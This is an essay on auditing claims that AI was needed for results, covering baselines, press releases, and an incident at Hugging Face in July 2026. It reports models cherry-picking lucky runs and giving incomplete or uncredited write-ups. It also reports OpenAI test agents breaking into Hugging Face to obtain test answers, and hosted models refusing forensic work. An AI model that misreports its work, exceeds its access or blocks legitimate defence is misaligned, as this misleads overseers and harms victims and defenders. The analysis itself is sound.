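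Newer work in a neighbouring field shows where such an advantage goes. Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, studied programs that decide where to put material in a structure so that it is as stiff as possible. They took one AI method and improved the comparison a step at a time:

| Comparison | AI method's speed advantage |
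|---|---|
| Times given in the original article | 134 times |
| Both original programs rerun on one computer | 78.6 times |
| Older method rewritten to run efficiently | 18.6 times |
| Older method also stopped once its design was as stiff as the AI's | 3.5 times |

Yang and Wang chose the stopping point after seeing the results. That choice favours the older method, but the AI was still ahead. A second AI method was slower than the older one on all six test problems. Of six other methods, two kept their advantage, one kept a smaller advantage, one fell behind, and two could not be compared fairly. Weak comparisons are evidently common in this field, but some of the gains are real.

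An exaggerated speed-up can lead to a false claim of indispensability when there is a deadline. Suppose a client wants a batch of designs by tomorrow, and the AI method produces it in an hour. If the reported speed-up is 134-fold, the older method would seem to need more than five days, and the team would seem to have needed the AI. But if the actual speed-up is 3.5-fold, the team could have finished in three and a half hours without it.

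Building a strong comparison used to take an expert days or weeks, which is one reason people skipped it. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, had Claude Opus 5 do it. They took 36 prediction tasks from studies that had each introduced a new deep-learning model in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* or a related journal. For each task, Opus 5 wrote a basic alternative that had to run within 30 minutes on ordinary processors. The typical alternative achieved 95.5% of the published model's improvement over a trivial guess. On 12 of the 36 tasks, it did at least as well as the published model.

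In most of the tasks, Opus 5 could read the score it had to match, although not the test answers. The alternatives weren't always simple, since nearly a third of the scripts used a library for building neural networks. The published model stayed ahead on 24 tasks. The 12 tasks where it tied or lost show that those studies didn't need their specialised models, but a leading AI model wrote the alternatives, so the results don't show that people could have managed without AI.

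People who make claims about general-purpose models have even more freedom. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that the people announcing a better model usually choose its competitors, test those competitors themselves and decide which benchmarks to report.

### Press releases and headlines

The best-known evidence on press releases comes from health research. In a 2014 *BMJ* study, Petroc Sumner, a psychologist at Cardiff University, and colleagues compared 462 press releases from British universities with the papers behind them and the news stories that followed. A third of the releases claimed more about cause and effect than the paper did. When a release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't.

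An observational study found that much of the exaggeration people blame on journalists was already in the universities' own press releases, though some findings may tempt press officers and journalists alike to exaggerate. Exaggerated releases did not clearly get more coverage. In a later randomised trial by members of the same group, releases with more careful claims got coverage about as often as the others, so press officers may be giving up accuracy without gaining coverage.

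These percentages may not apply to AI, but the mistake is similar. A health press release changes "people who eat this are healthier" to "eating this makes people healthier". A press release about AI changes "we used the model and found the flaw" to "we found the flaw because of the model", and a headline writer can then change that to "only AI could have found it".

Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, object to headlines of the form "AI scientist discovers X" because they hide the people who prepared the data, ran the experiments and knew the field. Both work at Hugging Face, which hosts shared datasets and models, so they have a professional interest in seeing such work credited. Yet their own introduction makes similar omissions. It describes rentosertib, under an earlier code name, as the first "fully AI-designed drug" to get positive results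 in phase 2, which leaves out the chemists. It also credits BenevolentAI with repurposing baricitinib and gaining authorisation within a year, without mentioning Eli Lilly or the government trial.

### Races for priority and money

A company racing a rival has little time to look for reasons why its result might be less impressive than it seems. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, and the executive deleted his post. The work was still useful, and he could have announced it accurately as a literature search.

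The same thing happened on a smaller scale in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of them, number 397, had appeared in China's selection test for the 2012 International Mathematical Olympiad. Another was open, but it was minor and was solved with known methods.

A hasty claim can still be true. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-medal score at that year's Olympiad, graded by former medallists it had recruited. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score, certified by the organisers. OpenAI's score was just as good, but readers had to take more of it on trust. A computer could check the proofs in the Navier–Stokes announcements of September 2026, which came half a day apart, but it couldn't check who had needed what to produce them.

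Companies also have a financial incentive to overstate their AI's role. Both of the drug companies mentioned above later sold shares to the public, BenevolentAI in Amsterdam in 2022 and Insilico in Hong Kong at the end of 2025. To investors in such a company, a drug that its AI discovered is worth more than one that chemists discovered with some help from AI, because only the first suggests that the software will discover another. This incentive doesn't show that either company exaggerated, but an auditor should expect it.

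Academics also have an incentive to report positive results. McGreivy and Hakim note that careers in scientific machine learning depend on the presumption that it will be useful, so researchers who publish negative results can weaken the case for their own field.

### The study that MIT disowned

In November 2024 a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper about an AI tool at the research laboratory of a large, unnamed US company. The student wrote that the company had given the tool to 1,018 scientists in random order, and that those who had it discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Two prominent MIT economists praised the paper, and newspapers covered it widely.

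If genuine, the paper would have been some of the best evidence that AI was responsible for discoveries. Random assignment provides a comparison case, and counting everyone's output avoids selecting only the successes. But in January 2025 a computer scientist raised doubts about the paper with the two economists, who alerted MIT. In May the university announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It cited privacy rules and did not publish its findings, so outsiders don't know whether anyone invented the data.

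An auditor who analysed only the paper's numbers would probably have approved it. The useful check was simply to ask which company this was and speak to someone who worked in its laboratory.

### When the model writes the report

People increasingly learn what an AI system did from the system's own account. A test that Epoch AI published in October 2026 shows how far such an account can be from the truth. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked the models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training AI models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. The target was the improvement from a method that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen.

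On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and at equal running times it achieved 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs. Picking the best of such runs can make a useless method look good by luck. For example, if a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will on average be almost two points too high. In their transcripts, both models recognised the problem, but they went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how new their methods were.

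Newer models, which had probably seen the human paper in training, did better but did not fully match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly copying the human method, and it did not mention where the idea came from. A reader of only its write-up could have credited the model with inventing something that people had already published.

This was one task, and Epoch AI is unsure how much of the behaviour was deliberate. But like the useless tool's users, the two models made many attempts and reported the best, though they did so privately rather than in public. A company that bases its announcement on a model's summary will repeat the exaggeration in good faith.

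### Who gains from a low estimate

People who say that AI was not needed can also have conflicts of interest. The study that cast the most doubt on Claude Mythos came from AISLE, a competitor. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert who reportedly advises AISLE, called Mythos marketing hype and cited the study as his main evidence. Readers who treated the study and his criticism as independent were probably mistaken.

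Critics also choose which famous results to test, and a paper showing that a famous speed-up disappears is easier to publish than one showing that it survives. Mathematicians and doctors may prefer to believe that a machine wasn't necessary, as may a company whose staff want credit for the work.

Developers' interests are less simple. A company that sells a model gains when customers think it is useful. It may also gain when they think it is dangerous, because a model too powerful to release sounds worth paying for, and because the company can cite the danger to justify choosing who gets access. But governments are more likely to restrict a model with a reputation for danger, so a developer may sometimes prefer to play down what its model can do.

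A stake in the result is a reason to check a claim but not enough to reject it. Semgrep, like AISLE, sells code scanning, but its rerun supported Mythos on the harder of the two flaws. Results that hurt whoever reports them deserve more weight than usual. AISLE's count of the cheap models' false positives weakened AISLE's own argument, so it is probably the most trustworthy number in the study.

### What the remedies would catch

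The most direct remedy for selection is to register attempts in advance. A company or laboratory would give an outside body a dated plan stating the task, the budget, the comparison case and what would count as success. In medicine, registration became a requirement around 2000. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that among large US government-funded trials for heart disease, 17 of the 30 published before 2000 found a significant benefit, but only 2 of the 25 published afterwards did. Other practices changed as well, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

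Registration would catch unreported failures and repeated attempts to get a lucky run. It would miss a company that solves the problem privately and registers it the next day, and it can't help with emergencies such as cyberattacks, which nobody can register in advance. If the plan compares the AI with a weak alternative, registering it won't make the comparison stronger. It also matters who holds the plan. Yang and Wang fixed many of their choices beforehand but kept the proof in their own records, without an outside timestamp. In a Princeton project that tests AI research claims, the coauthors logged their own predictions before the runs, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), which at least stops them from saying later that they expected the result.

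Publishing the number of failures takes less work, and companies can do it afterwards. OpenAI's mathematics release in October 2026 included enough information to calculate a success rate of about 9%. But someone still has to decide what counts as one success. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) describe that release in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* as 719 manuscripts in 372 families, so a headline could use either number. Even an honest success rate with AI needs to be compared with the rate without it. In the invented example, readers can tell that the tool with a 5% success rate is useless only if they know that companies without it also succeeded 5% of the time.

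Logs of prompts and human interventions would show when a model received the key idea from its user or when a write-up left out failed runs. Epoch AI used transcripts to learn why its models acted as they did. Eigner and colleagues want a report based on such a log to show which decisions the person made and which the AI made. They would also freeze the list of claims before checking begins, so that nobody can swap a hard claim for an easier one, and would allow the word "proved" only for a general proof or an exact certificate. A log doesn't include anything that happened outside it, such as a conversation over lunch, and its owner can edit it unless someone else keeps a copy.

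Contribution statements are a much shorter version of the same record. Many journals already show which author did what using CRediT, a list of 14 roles such as software and supervision. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) propose extending it with CRediT-AIR, which rates the AI's involvement in each role from 0 (none) to 5 (largely autonomous) and names the model. For their own paper, they gave AI a 2 for developing the ideas, a 3 for the formal analysis and a 0 for supervision. Under a rival scheme, GAIDeT, people describe which tasks they delegated to AI. Its developers complain in infoDOCKET's *GAIDeT* (2025) that many disclosures are missing or as vague as "We used ChatGPT to improve clarity".

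Such statements would catch AI involvement that authors now leave out, and would make it harder for a press office to call a paper the work of an AI. They can't show that the AI was necessary, because the scale measures how much it did. A model rated 2 for ideas may have supplied the only idea that mattered. *From Formulation to Articulation* instead proposes describing identifiable parts of a work, such as a single lemma or counterexample, which is closer to what an auditor needs. Authors also fill in these statements themselves. Bianchini and Coroama acknowledge that existing CRediT statements can reflect negotiation among coauthors, and an AI cannot object to its rating.

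Outside auditors can catch problems that no form will, including weak comparisons and experiments that never took place. Automated baselines like those of Ellington and colleagues could make part of this work routine. But auditors see only the cases and files they are given, and an auditor paid by the company may want to be hired again. Auditors also disagree. Yang and Wang checked 28 published speed claims for evidence that the competing designs were equally good, and had language models do the same. Yang and Wang found the evidence missing in 11 claims, and the models found it missing in eight.

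Legal action is the strictest remedy for exaggerated claims, but it applies to the fewest of them. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements totaling $400,000 with two investment advisers that had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. The prosecutors allege that he said AI completed the purchases when contract workers did almost all of them by hand.

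Those cases concern whether the AI existed or did the work. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) came closer to addressing how an AI compares with the alternative when it announced a case against DoNotPay in September 2024. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

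None of these cases depended on whether a result had needed AI, but the FTC's general rule could apply to a claim that AI was needed, since it requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A company that advertises its scanner as the only one able to find a certain flaw should therefore have tested the alternatives before advertising. The rule covers advertising, so it would not apply to a scientist who thanks a chatbot in an interview, or to an official who tells a committee that an attack would have succeeded without AI.

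## Worked audit of the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

Within ten days of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, headline writers were crediting a Chinese AI model with stopping it. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing, though nobody at Hugging Face knew that yet. Hugging Face's staff had first tried to study the attack with leading commercial models run on their developers' servers, which refused much of the work. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and ran it on their own machines. Many people concluded that American safeguards had hindered the defence and a Chinese model had rescued it.

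The published records support a smaller claim, that GLM-5.2 probably helped Hugging Face understand the attack much faster than people could have alone. Nothing suggests that it noticed or stopped the attack.

### Three outcomes and their dates

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the attackers out, and reconstructed what they had done. An auditor has to treat these as separate successes.

The main record is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. Hugging Face followed it on 27 July with a longer technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). OpenAI's account comes mostly from its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

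| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 13 | Cuts the attackers' network access; their last recorded action is at 14:14 UTC | |
| By Thursday 16 | Meets refusals from hosted models, analyses the log with GLM-5.2 and discloses the attack | |
| Friday 17 | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| Sunday 19 | | Receives an alert about its agents' behaviour inside its own network |
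| Monday 20 | Tells OpenAI that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and makes the connection |
| Tuesday 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible and that it has given Hugging Face trusted access |
| Monday 27 | Publishes the technical timeline | |

### Detection

AI helped detect the attack. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort the alerts from its security tools, and the system flagged the intrusion by correlating several of these signals. The company's disclosure doesn't name that model, and it names GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, only for the later analysis. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, therefore went further than the disclosure in reporting that the company used the Chinese model to detect the attack.

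The technical timeline makes the detection look less impressive. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, reports that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the system did not rank them as urgent enough, and nobody connected them while the attack was running. The two accounts are compatible if the signals were connected only at the very end. By then the agents had spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to a passage reproduced in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

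Most of that time fell on a weekend. Hugging Face announced afterwards that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests, though the company doesn't say so, that some alerts had waited until Monday. If so, an analyst reading the queue on Monday might have noticed the attack without a language model, and so might a simple program that counts related alerts.

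Monday's alert queue would help settle this. If the model moved the important alerts from four-hundredth place to the top, Hugging Face probably needed it to catch the attack that day. If those alerts were already near the top, an analyst would probably have reached them by lunchtime.

OpenAI was another alternative source, but a slower one. Activity on its own network triggered its alert on 19 July, so the alert would probably have come even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. The next day OpenAI's staff found the stolen credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. They learned that it already had, which is how OpenAI discovered that the two companies were investigating the same attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

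Without its own detection system, Hugging Face would probably have heard about the attack around 20 July. AI-assisted detection therefore let it learn of the attack at most about a week earlier. This estimate could be too low, because Hugging Face's public disclosure may have made OpenAI's staff more alert.

OpenAI also had earlier chances to prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that it had warning signs weeks in advance. By Willison's account, OpenAI's agents caused an outage on 4 July, after which OpenAI cancelled the credentials they had obtained and repaired the flaw they had used. But the agents carried on, and the attack on Hugging Face began five days later. These warnings show that OpenAI could have prevented the attack, but they are poor evidence that it would have, because its response to them was not enough.

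### Containment

On 13 July the security team ended the agents' access and made it hard for them to return. "Stopped the attack" overstates what anyone did that day, because the agents already had some of the test answers they had broken in to find. Nobody knows how much more the agents would have done if the team had not acted.

According to the disclosure, Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the attackers in, removed the attackers from its systems, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The disclosure doesn't credit AI with any of these steps. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a report for security executives, lists three things that worked: replacing credentials in bulk, replacing servers instead of repairing them, and reconstructing the timeline with AI. The first two depend on good preparation, and a team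 can do both without a language model.

If GLM-5.2 contained the attack, it must have run before the attackers lost access. But Hugging Face describes running its analysis over the full log of the attackers' actions, which wasn't complete until the attack had ended. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* also places the model's work after containment. The claim therefore seems to fail this hoop test. The disclosure doesn't say when GLM-5.2 first ran, so Hugging Face could have used it earlier on part of the log, but there is no evidence that it did.

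AI may also have contributed to the clean-up by helping to identify which credentials needed replacing. The attackers had encoded much of what they took, and GLM-5.2 did some of the decoding. According to noze, decoding the data revealed four times as many stolen secrets as a simple search of the logs. A team that replaced only the credentials found by the simple search would have missed most of them.

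However, Hugging Face also began replacing credentials more widely as a precaution, which is disruptive but works even on credentials that nobody has found yet. The analysis probably made the clean-up more precise, and may have revealed something the wider replacement would have missed.

Containment also depended on detection, so if Hugging Face needed AI to notice the attack on Monday, it also needed AI to end it that day. That would support calling the unnamed model that sorted the alerts indispensable, but not GLM-5.2.

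### Reconstruction

The case for GLM-5.2 rests on the reconstruction of the attack. Hugging Face used AI agents built on the model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents worked out the order of events, identified traces that could reveal the same attackers elsewhere, determined which credentials were affected and separated real damage from decoys. The company wrote that this took hours rather than the usual days.

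That is a claim of acceleration, and it's the company's own estimate. A rough calculation suggests it is plausible. At one minute each, the final count of about 17,600 actions would take one person about 293 hours to read, or ten people almost four working days. The technical timeline groups the actions into about 6,280 clusters of related actions, which ten people could read in about ten and a half hours at one minute per cluster, but somebody would have to write a program to do the grouping. They would also need a program to decode the hidden data, which is routine work for an experienced analyst but takes time.

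The hours also cover only the first version. Hugging Face took until 27 July, two weeks after the attack, to publish its detailed timeline, and OpenAI contributed to it.

Whether the reconstruction needed AI therefore depends heavily on the deadline:

| Alternative source | Within about a day | By the end of July |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's analysts with ordinary programs | Probably not | Probably |
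| Outside forensic specialists | Probably not without AI of their own | Very likely |
| Another open-weight model | Probably | Very likely |
| Hosted models with their usual safeguards | Partly | Partly |
| Hosted models under trusted access | Only with approval in advance | Very likely |
| OpenAI's own records | No | Mostly |

A day's delay matters if the attackers can still use what they stole, or if customers need to know whether to protect themselves. Hugging Face hasn't identified anything that would have gone wrong if the analysis had taken until the following week, though its 16 July disclosure would presumably have been later or vaguer.

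Human analysts and outside specialists would very likely have reconstructed the attack eventually. Hugging Face was already working with outside specialists when it published the disclosure. If the specialists had used their own AI model, the reconstruction would still have needed AI, but not GLM-5.2.

Other open-weight models are the best evidence against a claim that only GLM-5.2 would have worked. Hugging Face hosts such models, so it had plenty to choose from. GLM-5.2 was about a month old, and if the attack had happened in May, the staff would have had to use another model. Forlini notes that GLM-5.2 was reportedly on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so an older open-weight model might have been slower or made more mistakes. But putting events in order and decoding data are fairly ordinary tasks for a model that can write code.

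An auditor could test this by giving the logs, which still exist, to several open-weight models that predate the published timeline, to the hosted models under trusted access, and to a team of analysts without AI. The auditor could then check each group's results against OpenAI's records of what its agents did. Audits of real attacks almost never have such records, because attackers don't usually share them.

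### The refusals

Hugging Face's disclosure did not name the models that had refused, mentioning only "frontier models behind commercial APIs" and the safeguards of their "providers". Forlini (2026) later reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that, according to the technical timeline, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and had "refused a large part of that work".

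This evidence covers only one company's models, which is narrower than many people assumed. It doesn't establish that OpenAI's or Google's would have refused too. The refusals were also partial. According to noze, the safeguards treated analyzing an attack the same as launching one. Some of the other work, such as sorting events by time, might have gone through if the staff had split it into smaller requests without the attack code. That would have been slow and annoying during an investigation, and it might not have worked.

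Trusted access would probably have solved the problem, since it exists for this kind of user. OpenAI granted it to Hugging Face within about a day of discovering the connection between the two incidents. That is a poor guide to how long other defenders would wait, because OpenAI's own agents had just attacked Hugging Face. It is also weak evidence of how quickly Anthropic, whose models had refused to help, would have granted access. Hugging Face doesn't say in its disclosure whether it had applied to either company's programme before the attack.

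Because of the safeguards, Hugging Face's staff spent time on refused requests and on getting GLM-5.2 running. If they began after the attack ended, this took at most about three days, because the disclosure came out on Thursday with the analysis done. It may have taken only an hour or two. A company without the hardware to run a large model, or without staff who knew how, would have lost more time.

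### Keeping the data in-house

Hugging Face said another benefit of using a local model was that the attack data and the credentials in it stayed on the company's own systems. Looser safeguards on hosted models, or trusted access to them, would not have achieved this, because a more permissive Opus would still have run on another company's computers.

If privacy had been a firm requirement, the refusals would hardly matter to the audit, since Hugging Face would never have used a hosted model. But it tried the hosted models first, with requests that contained real attack commands. Some of that material had presumably reached a provider before the safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face describes the privacy of the local model as a "second benefit", and it seems to have been a welcome result of the switch rather than the reason for it.

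It was still a substantial benefit. A stolen credential is dangerous for as long as it works, so sending a log full of them to another company is riskiest in the first hours of an investigation. A simple program to remove the credentials before sending the log would have missed about three-quarters of them, because they were encoded. Hugging Face also had good reason to be careful about which AI company saw the evidence, since it didn't yet know whose model had powered the attack and considered it possible that it was a hosted one.

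Keeping everything in-house can also delay identifying the attacker. By 20 July Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation but hadn't identified OpenAI's agents as the attackers. The two companies worked that out only when they compared credentials. If Hugging Face had shared its list of suspicious servers and accounts with the main AI developers on 14 July, OpenAI might have recognised its own server several days earlier. Sharing such a list is much safer than sharing the whole log.

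### Verdicts

In the scheduling company's case, the narrowest claim was that it needed its model with fewer safeguards. Here that becomes two claims, because the disputed safeguards were on Opus and Fable, which Hugging Face gave up on, not on GLM-5.2.

One version of the claim is that Hugging Face needed looser safeguards on the hosted models. This is false, because it got its reconstruction with those safeguards in place. The other is that it needed some model, from any developer, that wouldn't refuse the work. This version is much more plausible and appears in the last row below.

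The percentages are rough judgements from the published accounts, and each is the chance that the outcome would have failed without the thing named:

| What was supposedly needed | Detection by 13 July | Containment, once staff knew of the attack | Reconstruction within about a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI of any kind | 40% | 10% | 85% |
| A leading model | 10% | 3% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | Under 2% | Under 2% | 5% |
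| A model that would not refuse | 5% | 5% | 65% |

The figure for detection by AI of any kind is the least certain. Checking Monday's alert queue could move it to 10% or 90%. The 85% for reconstruction would fall to perhaps 30% if the deadline were the end of July, since Hugging Face could have had its specialists' findings and OpenAI's records by then. The 65% would fall if someone showed that Opus could do the job in smaller pieces, or that another company's hosted model would have accepted the log.

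Most of this evidence comes from Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in open-weight models, and noze points out that no outside investigator had confirmed the company's timeline. But Hugging Face also reported that its alerts had not combined into a warning in time, which reflects poorly on it. OpenAI's report also supports the order of events. When OpenAI called on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI was calling about.

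### How people used the case

The press tended to credit GLM-5.2 with stopping the attack rather than investigating it. The text of SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) accurately separates cutting off the attacker from analysing the logs, but the headline conflates the two. Two days later, Shen's (2026) headline, *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, credited the model with containing the hack. The headline of Wei's (2026) opinion piece, *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, presented a partial refusal of forensic work as a failure to stop an attack. In August, a longer version of the headline of Udinmwen's (2026) *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* also credited the model with containing its OpenAI rival.

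OpenAI may have accidentally contributed to the confusion. On 21 July, the day before Shen's article appeared, OpenAI (2026) wrote in a statement that Hugging Face had already begun "containment and forensic reconstruction with their own open-source models". This probably means that the models did only the reconstruction, but a reader could easily think they did the containment too.

People with very different aims used the case. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, quoted experts who saw it as proof of the value of China's open approach to AI. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, in the American newsletter The Batch, compared the case with the newsletter team's own experience and said closed models had "failed to defend the company", although they had actually failed to help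 with the investigation.

Forlini reports that David Sacks, until recently the Trump administration's leading official on AI, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble, and that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security". The guardrails did delay the reconstruction by the hours or days that the staff lost, but nothing in the incident suggests that they impaired detection or containment. The claim that there is no reason for the limits is much larger, and one delayed investigation can't establish it, because it depends on what attackers would do with the same models.

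Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an active incident, and that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". These claims fit the evidence better, although most or all of the work the tools refused seems to have come after the attackers had lost access. Delangue also argued that open-source AI is the fastest way to give every defender the capabilities that attackers have. His company would benefit if people agreed, and the incident tested only one defender, which was unusually well equipped to run an open model at short notice.

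His own company's disclosure was more careful. It said, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and added that Hugging Face was sharing its experience with the providers. It advised other defenders to choose and check a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it. Four days later, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide on Hugging Face's website, turned this advice into practical instructions. The advice is sound even if GLM-5.2 was easy to replace, since a team that had another open-weight model ready on 13 July would have lost no time to refusals and kept its data just as private.

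## Testing claims of harm by the same standard

After the Hugging Face attack, David Sacks said that American models need no limits on tasks that Chinese models already handle. This is a claim about marginal harm, the harm an AI system adds beyond what people could do with what they already have. An auditor can test such a claim by asking the but-for question about misuse, which is whether the attacker would have failed without the model.

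Misuse adds a complication because a model can make each attempt more likely to succeed and also lead more people to try. Suppose 100 people a year attempt a certain fraud and 10% succeed. If a new model raises the success rate to 12% and the number of attempts to 150, successful frauds rise from 10 to 18. Only two of the eight additional frauds come from people who would have tried anyway.

### Where the idea comes from

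*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known treatment of marginal harm, under the name "marginal risk". The paper is about open-weight models, which worry people partly because developers can't withdraw them after release. Its method has six steps: describe the threat and who is behind it, estimate the risk that exists without open models, list the existing defences, give evidence of the added risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state the assumptions.

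"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applies a framework for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk open models add beyond existing technology, to seven earlier studies of misuse. It finds six of them incomplete, but stresses that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. Its own preliminary analysis rates the marginal risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools such as fuzzers. It rates the risk as considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these much easier to produce than Photoshop had, and there were already victims.

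Such judgements can quickly become outdated. The first of these answers depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between them. Both assumptions were in dispute by 2026.

The idea spread quickly. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, summarised the six steps within months. In July 2024 a US Commerce Department agency used marginal risk in its report on open-weight models, and recommended monitoring instead of restricting them. Developers now apply the idea to their own closed models too. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 risk report, thezvi welcomed Anthropic's decision to assess both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk given everyone else's.

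Auditors need both figures because the baseline changes as new models are released. If ten developers in turn each release a model that makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous one did, each can truthfully say that it added little, but together they have made the attack about 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

### What uplift studies have found

Uplift studies measure the marginal effect directly by comparing people who have the model with people who have only ordinary resources. In biology, researchers give both groups harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous work.

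Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models, without the usual safety filters, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that represent the skills needed to make a virus. The researchers registered the main measure in advance, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

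Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect in either direction. People with AI got further through most of the procedures, and on one task, growing cells, they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

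If AI never causes a failure, that estimate implies about a 30% chance that a novice who succeeded at a typical task with AI needed it (the probability of necessity). The chance is 62% at the top of the estimate's range, and at the bottom there is no evidence that anyone needed AI.

A study of work done at a computer, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. The researchers gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

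The two results are compatible because, as in drug development, help with one step matters less when another step is the bottleneck. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos could show them what to do with their hands.

Both studies compared AI with no AI, so they test only the broadest claim, that someone needed AI of some kind. They can't show that anyone needed a particular model. They also provide little evidence about safeguards, although about 90% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite them. All the models date from 2025 and are now well behind the best. Neither study could measure whether AI tempts more people to try, because the researchers chose the task.

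### "Capabilities they could not find anywhere else"

In August 2026 Anthropic made a much narrower claim to explain why Claude Fable 5 still blocked professional biology research after an update that let more everyday questions through. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's assessments showed the model could give a malicious user "capabilities they could not find anywhere else".

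If that is literally true, every rival model falls short, and so does Claude Opus 5, which answers the requests that Fable 5 blocks. The best evidence would be a trial that randomly assigned similar people to use an unfiltered Fable 5, Opus 5, the best rival model or the best open-weight model, with outside graders who didn't know which was which. Anthropic's post doesn't describe such a trial or give any data.

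The fullest published evidence is in the system card, a long safety report that Anthropic issued in June for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. The company tested it in several ways:

| Exercise | People who used the model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a biological attack | Five teams of three | No group without the model reported |
| Planning a chemical attack | Seven chemists | Three chemists with only the internet |
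| Defending a crop against disease | Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Generalists against specialists, all with the model |
| Automated tests | None | Older Claude models, specialised software and human scores |

In the crop exercise, two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams, and graders estimated that the 16-hour projects would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. These results are good evidence that AI sped up the work, though the figure for working without AI is a guess. They don't show that another leading model would have done worse.

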